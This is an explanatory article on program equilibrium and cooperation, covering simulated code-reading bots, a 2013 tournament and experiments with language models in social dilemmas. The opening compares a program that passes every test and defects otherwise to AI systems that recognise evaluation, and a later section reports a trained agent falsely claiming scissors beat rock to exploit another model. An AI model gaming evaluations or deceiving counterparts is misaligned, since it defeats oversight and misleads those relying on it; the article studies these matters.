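In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if even one player can deviate without being detected. That player will defect in any equilibrium, and the other player would then get 0 by cooperating.

Testing a program's behaviour doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if player 2 sees only how player 1's program acts in a set of tests, player 1 can submit a program that passes every test and defects otherwise. Tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game. The researchers compare such a program to AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

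### Which programs spread when all code is visible

The folk theorem allows many equilibria, and Duclaux and colleagues used simulations to see which ones a population would reach. Their eight programs included CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four run the opponent against simple programs before choosing a move:

- TitForTatBot is Oesterheld's level 1 program, which does what the opponent would do against CooperateBot.
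- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent would do against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with other programs if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent.

The payoffs were 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Exploiting a cooperator earned only 1 point more than cooperating with it, compared with 2 points more under the payoffs used here, so the temptation to defect was weaker.

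All the equilibria, including those in which players choose their programs at random, fall into three groups. Both players cooperate in every game in the first group, in 11 out of 18 games in the second, and in none in the third. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot at least a ninth of the time.

DupocBot is necessary because it defects against programs that exploit others. Its defection keeps DefectBots out of a mixture of DupocBots and CooperateBots as long as CooperateBots make up no more than two thirds of the mixture, or half under the payoffs used here.

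The researchers then simulated 1,000 populations with random starting shares of each program, using replicator dynamics, a model in which a program's share of the population grows when it scores above average and shrinks when it scores below. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. DupocBot survived in every population, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it in 955 of them.

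Adding two more programs reduced the success rate slightly, to 97.5%. One of them cooperates with every program except DupocBot, and its cooperation with DefectBot gives DefectBot an advantage when DupocBot is rare. The simulations also use the unproven assumption that DupocBot can't find a short enough proof that DBot or EBot will cooperate. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

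These results make cooperation look more likely than the folk theorem alone does, but they provide no evidence about fairness, because none of the eight programs offers an unequal deal like the one with the 60% rule.

### How much the programs need to see

Duclaux and colleagues then gave the same eight programs only partial information about each other. Each program received a belief that gave more weight to programs similar to its actual opponent. Programs counted as similar in one version if they acted alike against the eight opponents, and in the other if their code had a similar structure.

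The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a transparency of 0.5 provides 1.5 bits on average. They also gave the programs a caution level. At a level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it calculates at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with.

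The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated with each other about 20% of the time.

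Programs can therefore cooperate without seeing each other's full code, but cautious programs need to see more of it. Partial information also lets opponents exploit DupocBot, because the bot may prove that most programs on its list would cooperate when its actual opponent is one of the others.

The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on the assumption about DupocBot's unproven matches. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but cooperation also appeared in some separate ranges of low transparency, so there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues don't prove that more transparency always helps. More information lets programs detect more deviations, but it also changes what they do.

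### Institutions as programs

Critch and colleagues apply the theory to human institutions as well as software. A company can read another company's bylaws before dealing with it, much as a program reads its opponent's code. Kalai and colleagues note that legal contracts are already conditional commitments, because each party promises to honour the contract if the other does.

In Filan's interview, Oesterheld adds the example of governments, which have constitutions, laws and announced policies such as not negotiating with terrorists. A foreign government can read these and learn about the people who apply them. He thinks the comparison is helpful but acknowledges that some people dislike computer scientists describing everything as a program.

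The comparison is weakest where an institution's rules leave room for judgement. Critch and colleagues assume that each institution can see the other's true operating procedures, which may differ from its published rules. If officials can depart from the rules without outsiders noticing, publishing the rules won't make cooperation stable.

Even accurate rules may be hard to interpret. Critch and colleagues argue that designers often can't foresee the outcome of a single game between two fully specified programs, so it makes little sense to assume the designers are in equilibrium with each other. Two institutions that publish their procedures in good faith could therefore be surprised by the result.

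Institutions can also change their rules, but often only slowly and in public. A government that needs several months to amend a law can therefore make a credible commitment about a decision due next week. An AI system whose owner can replace its code in seconds needs some other safeguard to make its commitments credible.

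## Experiments with written programs and language models

In 2013, members of an online forum held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program could read its opponent's source code. The three highest-scoring programs, out of 21 entries, ignored the code and picked their moves at random. The winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate. The theorems about FairBot and PrudentBot don't predict this result because they cover matches between particular programs, while the outcome of a tournament also depends on which programs enter.

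Language models raise a further problem because their cooperation may come from habits learned in training, the wording of their instructions, or a calculation of payoffs.

### Programs written by people

The winner of the 2013 tournament scored 39 points, the next two entries scored 38 and 36, and the average score was 29. A program that defected in every match scored 34 and tied for fourth place. Three people submitted CooperateBots. One of these scored 24, and only two of the 21 entries scored less.

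One participant submitted a CooperateBot because he expected the other entries to cooperate with it and perhaps fail to cooperate with each other. He had read the public discussion beforehand and found many ideas for enforcing cooperation but few for exploiting naive programs. Another participant pointed out that people who planned to exploit others had no reason to announce it. A second CooperateBot designer had simulated many of the proposed programs and found that CooperateBot did fairly well against them. He also barely knew Scheme, the tournament's programming language.

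Random programs are hard to predict by simulation. If a random program cooperates with probability *q*, and its opponent runs it once and copies the result, the opponent also cooperates with probability *q*, but independently of the random program's actual move. With the payoffs used here, the random program averages 1 + 3*q* − *q*² against this opponent, 5 − 2*q* against CooperateBot and 1 − *q* against DefectBot.

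The table shows an invented field in which 40% of opponents copy a simulated move, 30% always cooperate and 30% always defect.

| Program | Against copiers | Against cooperators | Against defectors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Always defects | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Cooperates 3/8 of the time | 1.98 | 4.25 | 0.63 | 2.26 |
| Identifies each type correctly | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.00 |

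A random program that leans towards defecting does slightly better here than one that always cooperates or always defects. But a program that could identify its opponents would do much better than all three, so the success of random programs in 2013 suggests that few entrants used their opponents' code well. Luck also affects a random program's score, and a rerun might have changed the top rankings.

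Part of the difficulty is that time limits rule out FairBot's unlimited search. One participant said that even a flowchart of the ideal program was hard to draw without a brute-force search through every possible proof.

The number of programs each player may enter also matters. After the later tournament, Filan realised that he could have used two of his three entries to help the third. A model in which each player submits one program leaves out this strategy.

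All the entries in such a tournament are hard-coded, whether or not they contain conditions. The 2013 results therefore show how well people's rules did against each other, but not how agents that weigh the payoffs themselves would do. The results don't contradict the theorems, since two FairBots would have cooperated if two people had been able to enter them.

### Whether language models understand the code

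Language models can write these programs and read their opponents' programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public software library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers.

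Some models answered directly, while others first wrote out their reasoning step by step. In the hardest version, the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so that a model couldn't recognise tit-for-tat by name.

| Model | Original code, direct answer | Original code, step by step | Names replaced, direct answer | Names replaced, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
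| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 41.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 68.5% | 83.0% | 49.8% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| o4-mini (a reasoning model) | 87.6% | – | 84.2% | – |

o4-mini had the best result, 88.0%, when the researchers hid only the comments and the names of the strategies. It still got about 29 of the 239 programs wrong. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the effect of replacing all the names as minor, which is true of the strongest models, but Qwen 2.5 Coder's direct answers became no better than chance. Models were also significantly less accurate on programs that use randomness, the kind that did best in 2013.

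This test is much easier than the one FairBot has to pass. An opponent that always cooperates doesn't read the other program, so the model never has to predict a program that is predicting it.

### Programs written by language models

For the matches, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used one model, Kimi K2, and gave it three different sets of instructions:

- **Payoff-maximising** agents try only to get the highest score.
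- **Cooperative** agents try to get a high score without deceiving or exploiting the opponent.
- **Deceptive** agents may mislead the opponent, including through the way they write their code.

Each match had ten stages. At each stage, the model described a strategy in English and then wrote it as a program. The program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. The programs could read each other's full code as they ran, so the matches don't test the partial transparency that Duclaux and colleagues simulated. Before writing its next program, the model saw the opponent's last program and the results so far. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

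Experiments have also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gets 1 point for collecting a coin of their own colour, but loses 2 points if the other player takes it. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

In general, all three types scored highest against cooperative agents. The payoff-maximising and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't score much more than their opponents. Payoff-maximising agents were the strongest in the Coin Game, while no type was consistently ahead in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

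The instructions changed the programs. According to classifications by another model, GPT-4o, deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints much. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' last programs. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of all programs after the first stage as unrelated to the opponent's earlier submissions.

The programs soon stopped reading their opponents' code. The researchers traced how the opponent's code affected each program's calculations and found that its influence was greatest at the first stage and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many were variants of tit-for-tat. The language model Kimi K2 read its opponent's code between stages, then wrote a program that relied on the history of moves.

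The matches are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than they first appear, because over ten rounds a program can reward and punish its opponent without reading any code. Tit-for-tat isn't quite an equilibrium here, since the game has a known last round. A program that copies tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects scores 32 against it, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. A one-round game would show whether language models can achieve cooperation through the code alone.

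Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs from the matches to simulate a population of the three types. Like Duclaux and colleagues, they used replicator dynamics, in which types that score above average become more common. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the starting mixture determined the result.

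The researchers suggest that cooperative agents survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is effective and easy to write. Kimi K2 had probably also seen many descriptions of it in training. Cooperation died out in the less familiar game, which gives reason to doubt that the Prisoner's Dilemma result would carry over to other settings. The simulation also reuses recorded payoffs, whereas real agents could write new programs as the population changed.

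These matches combine hard-coded and reasoned cooperation, since each submitted program is hard-coded but a model reasoned about what to put in it. The same model wrote all the programs, so the differences between the three types come only from prompting.

### Models that choose their own moves

A model can also play directly, without submitting a program. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every model to maximise its own points and avoided familiar names for the games and actions. Their Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They also tested a public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game.

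In unmodified single-round games, all the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed in only about a fifth of cases. Its cooperation may not have reflected goodwill, because in some cases its written reasoning identified one action as better whatever the others did, but it still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

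GPT-4o averaged 0.72 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma because cooperating lowered its score. The five other models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28. A model that always defects should average 1.17 if it meets each of the six models equally often and only GPT-4o cooperates, half the time.

Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of mechanism to the games:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
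- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** Players can let a mediator choose their move, and the mediator's plan is public.
- **Contracts:** Players can agree on payments to each other that depend on their moves.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan, and the models voted on which one to use.

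Self-interested players could cooperate in equilibrium under any of these. In the repeated game, suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and then always defect. If another round follows with probability δ, cooperating forever yields 3/(1 − δ) with the payoffs used here, while defecting now yields 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more, so 0.8 is more than enough.

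A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The flexible lawyers in the divorce example work the same way.

A contract can require a lone defector to transfer more than 2 points to the cooperator. Like a fine of that size, the transfer makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, but the points stay with the players.

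The mechanisms produced very different results in practice. The table shows the models' average payoff on a scale from 0% (universal defection) to 100% (universal cooperation). "After selection" means after replicator dynamics had changed the mix of models.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | After selection | All four games | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 98% | 59% | 99% |
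| Reputation, partner's history only | 41% | – | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller history | 36% | – | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates always loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. The percentages for this game are therefore also the rates of cooperation.

Selection eliminated GPT-4o's occasional cooperation when the game had no mechanism to support it. When the game included repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed the models that had failed to take advantage of the mechanism, and nearly all the remaining play was cooperative.

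Reputation worked poorly because the models punished defection without properly rewarding cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners with no history. Cooperation under reputation tended to increase when further rounds were less likely, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

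Mediation and contracts each needed only one good proposal to work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case and better in some. At least one proposal usually won everyone's approval. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why contracts did better across the four games before selection.

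This study comes closest to derived cooperation. The prompt gave the models a selfish goal but no rule about when to cooperate. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by which choices would form an equilibrium, and they switched from defecting to cooperating when a mechanism meant that cooperating raised their own payoffs. Their written explanations don't prove what produced their choices, but a fixed disposition to cooperate or defect can't easily explain the switch.

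### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Earlier studies had linked selfish play to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. If all seven shared one pool, each token an agent contributed returned 0.23 tokens to that agent but 1.6 to the group.

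Before contributing, the agents also chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. A punishment cost 1 token and took 3 from the other agent. The prompt gave the agents no goal.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share who gave 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
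| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The top four conventional models all contributed more than any reasoning model. But o3-mini contributed more as the researchers raised its reasoning effort across three versions. Its payoff fell as its contributions rose, ending below the 40 tokens that each player would get if nobody contributed, which is possible because punishments destroy tokens. So the difference between conventional and reasoning models may come partly from their training rather than from reasoning during the game.

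Tewolde and colleagues also cite *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) as evidence that reasoning models are less cooperative. But in Tewolde and colleagues' own experiments, Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning defected as well. They speculate that developers now train even conventional models on text that reasoning models produced.

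The comparison has some weaknesses. Tewolde and colleagues asked every model except the non-reasoning Gemini to think step by step, so Qwen3-30B also reasoned before choosing. Comparing the two versions of Gemini avoids this problem, but when both defect almost every time, the comparison can't show whether reasoning would make a more cooperative model cooperate less. GPT-4o also reasoned step by step, and it cooperated about half the time.

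The instructions also differed, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left the goal open, whereas the later study told models to maximise their own points. In a one-round dilemma, a more capable model may defect simply because it follows that instruction more accurately. Together, these studies are good evidence that newer models often defect when they play for themselves in a single round, but weaker evidence that reasoning causes the defection. The success of contracts and mediation shows that the same reasoning can lead to cooperation when the payoffs support it.

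### Training a model to reciprocate

A developer can train a model to cooperate conditionally instead of relying on a prompt. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) compared four agents in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here: an agent hard-coded to cooperate, an agent hard-coded to defect, a model prompted to play tit-for-tat, and a model trained with a method called Advantage Alignment.

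The first experiments used ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes a move more likely if it led to a high reward for the player. When two models learned this way against each other, they ended up defecting in every model family tested, even though every family had started with a higher payoff than constant defection gives.

Advantage Alignment changes how much each move counts in training. Let *A*ₜ be the agent's advantage in round *t*, meaning how much better its later rewards were than in comparable games, and let *B*ₜ be the other agent's advantage. Ordinary training weights the agent's move by *A*ₜ. Advantage Alignment weights it by

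*A*ₜ + βγ*B*ₜ × (γ*A*ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …).

The number β sets the strength of the added term, and γ, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The sum in brackets is positive if the agent has been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly. Training favours moves that help the other player in the first case and moves that hurt the other player in the second, so the model learns to reciprocate.

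In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained and prompted models both behaved much like tit-for-tat. The next table shows what exact versions of the strategies earn per round over ten rounds.

| Payoff per round to | Always cooperates | Always defects | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

The trained agents came close to these figures, averaging 2.96 against each other. When the researchers removed the added term from the formula but kept the rest of the training, the average fell to 1.0. Against a defector, the trained agent lost only in the first round, when it cooperated.

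Prompting was less effective in two more complicated games. In one, the agents divide items worth 1 or 10 points to each agent, and both gain over time if each item goes to the agent that values it more. The hard-coded cooperator asks only for its fair share under that division, while the hard-coded defector always asks for everything.

| Match | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
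| Cooperator against defector | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Defector against defector | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Trained agent against trained agent | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Trained agent against defector | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Trained agent against cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |

The trained agents got about 86% of the highest possible total when they played each other, and defectors gained little from them. The trained agents also defected against the unconditional cooperator, as PrudentBot would, although nobody had instructed them to.

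The last game let players send messages about private information before dividing coins. Piche and colleagues trained new agents against fixed opponents. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, a new agent could not gain by exploiting its opponent and learned to cooperate. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without this training, a new agent began to exploit its opponent after about 50 training steps. It sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, which in this game would have entitled it to more coins, and the larger model accepted the claim. People have similarly taken advantage of cooperative machines.

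The method isn't reliable yet. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. The successful runs all used models from the Qwen 2.5 family. All three runs that used the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed output.

The study covers hard-coding, prompting and training, but it doesn't show that the trained agents derive cooperation from their goals. Nobody wrote tit-for-tat into them, but the training formula directly rewards reciprocity. Testing whether the agents weigh the payoffs during play would require changing the payoffs after training.

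### Cooperation that doesn't respond to the stakes

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, made this kind of change in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, with probability *p*, everyone loses all their remaining units.

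If the players reach the target with equal contributions, each pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − *p*). The group therefore does better by reaching the target only when *p* is above 1/2. When *p* is 0, a player who contributes loses money whatever the others do.

The researchers used copies of one model for all six players. In their usual prompt, they called the pool a "climate account" and stressed the need to reach the target, but didn't give the player a goal. In another prompt, they used neutral wording and told the player that only its own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution per player.

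| Model | Usual prompt, no risk | Usual prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

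With the usual prompt, four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half of their games at a 90% risk and in none at a 10% risk. Four of the models contributed even when there was no risk, which caution can't explain, though a very cautious player might contribute when the risk is low.

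Neutral wording alone barely changed this. Adding the selfish goal nearly eliminated the pointless contributions of Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite, but both still contributed 20 units once there was a 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed a small amount at low risk and the equal share at high risk. The effect of one sentence about goals also supports the suspicion that the instructions Tewolde and colleagues used caused part of the defection they observed.

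When asked separately, Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy earned more at each level of risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

The researchers also put single models among five scripted partners. For the four models other than Grok, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. In this respect the models resemble FairBot, which responds to its opponent but not to the payoffs, but they were less careful than FairBot. The models played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best strategy was to contribute the equal share. Grok wasted an average of 16.2 units per game after generous partners had secured the target.

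Agents that follow a fixed habit can seem to cooperate skilfully until their partners change. Groups of six Gemini Flash-Lite agents always reached the target exactly. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku agents contributed slightly more than necessary, so they could still reach the target without that last contribution.

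This study mainly tests the models' default behaviour and how far prompting changes it. When the payoffs changed, most of the models' defaults did no better than hard-coded rules would, although they aren't strictly hard-coded, since no designer wrote "contribute 2 per round" into a program. The results come from one game and one model per company. The versions of Qwen and Grok tested lacked extended reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether more reasoning would have helped them respond to the stakes.

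Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents copying whichever model earned more. All members of a group face the same outcome, so those who contribute less keep more. In a population of six agents, copying therefore favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk, groups in this population reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if each model was equally likely to be chosen. With 30 agents who met in random groups, copying favoured Gemini Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because agents also benefited from being in successful groups.
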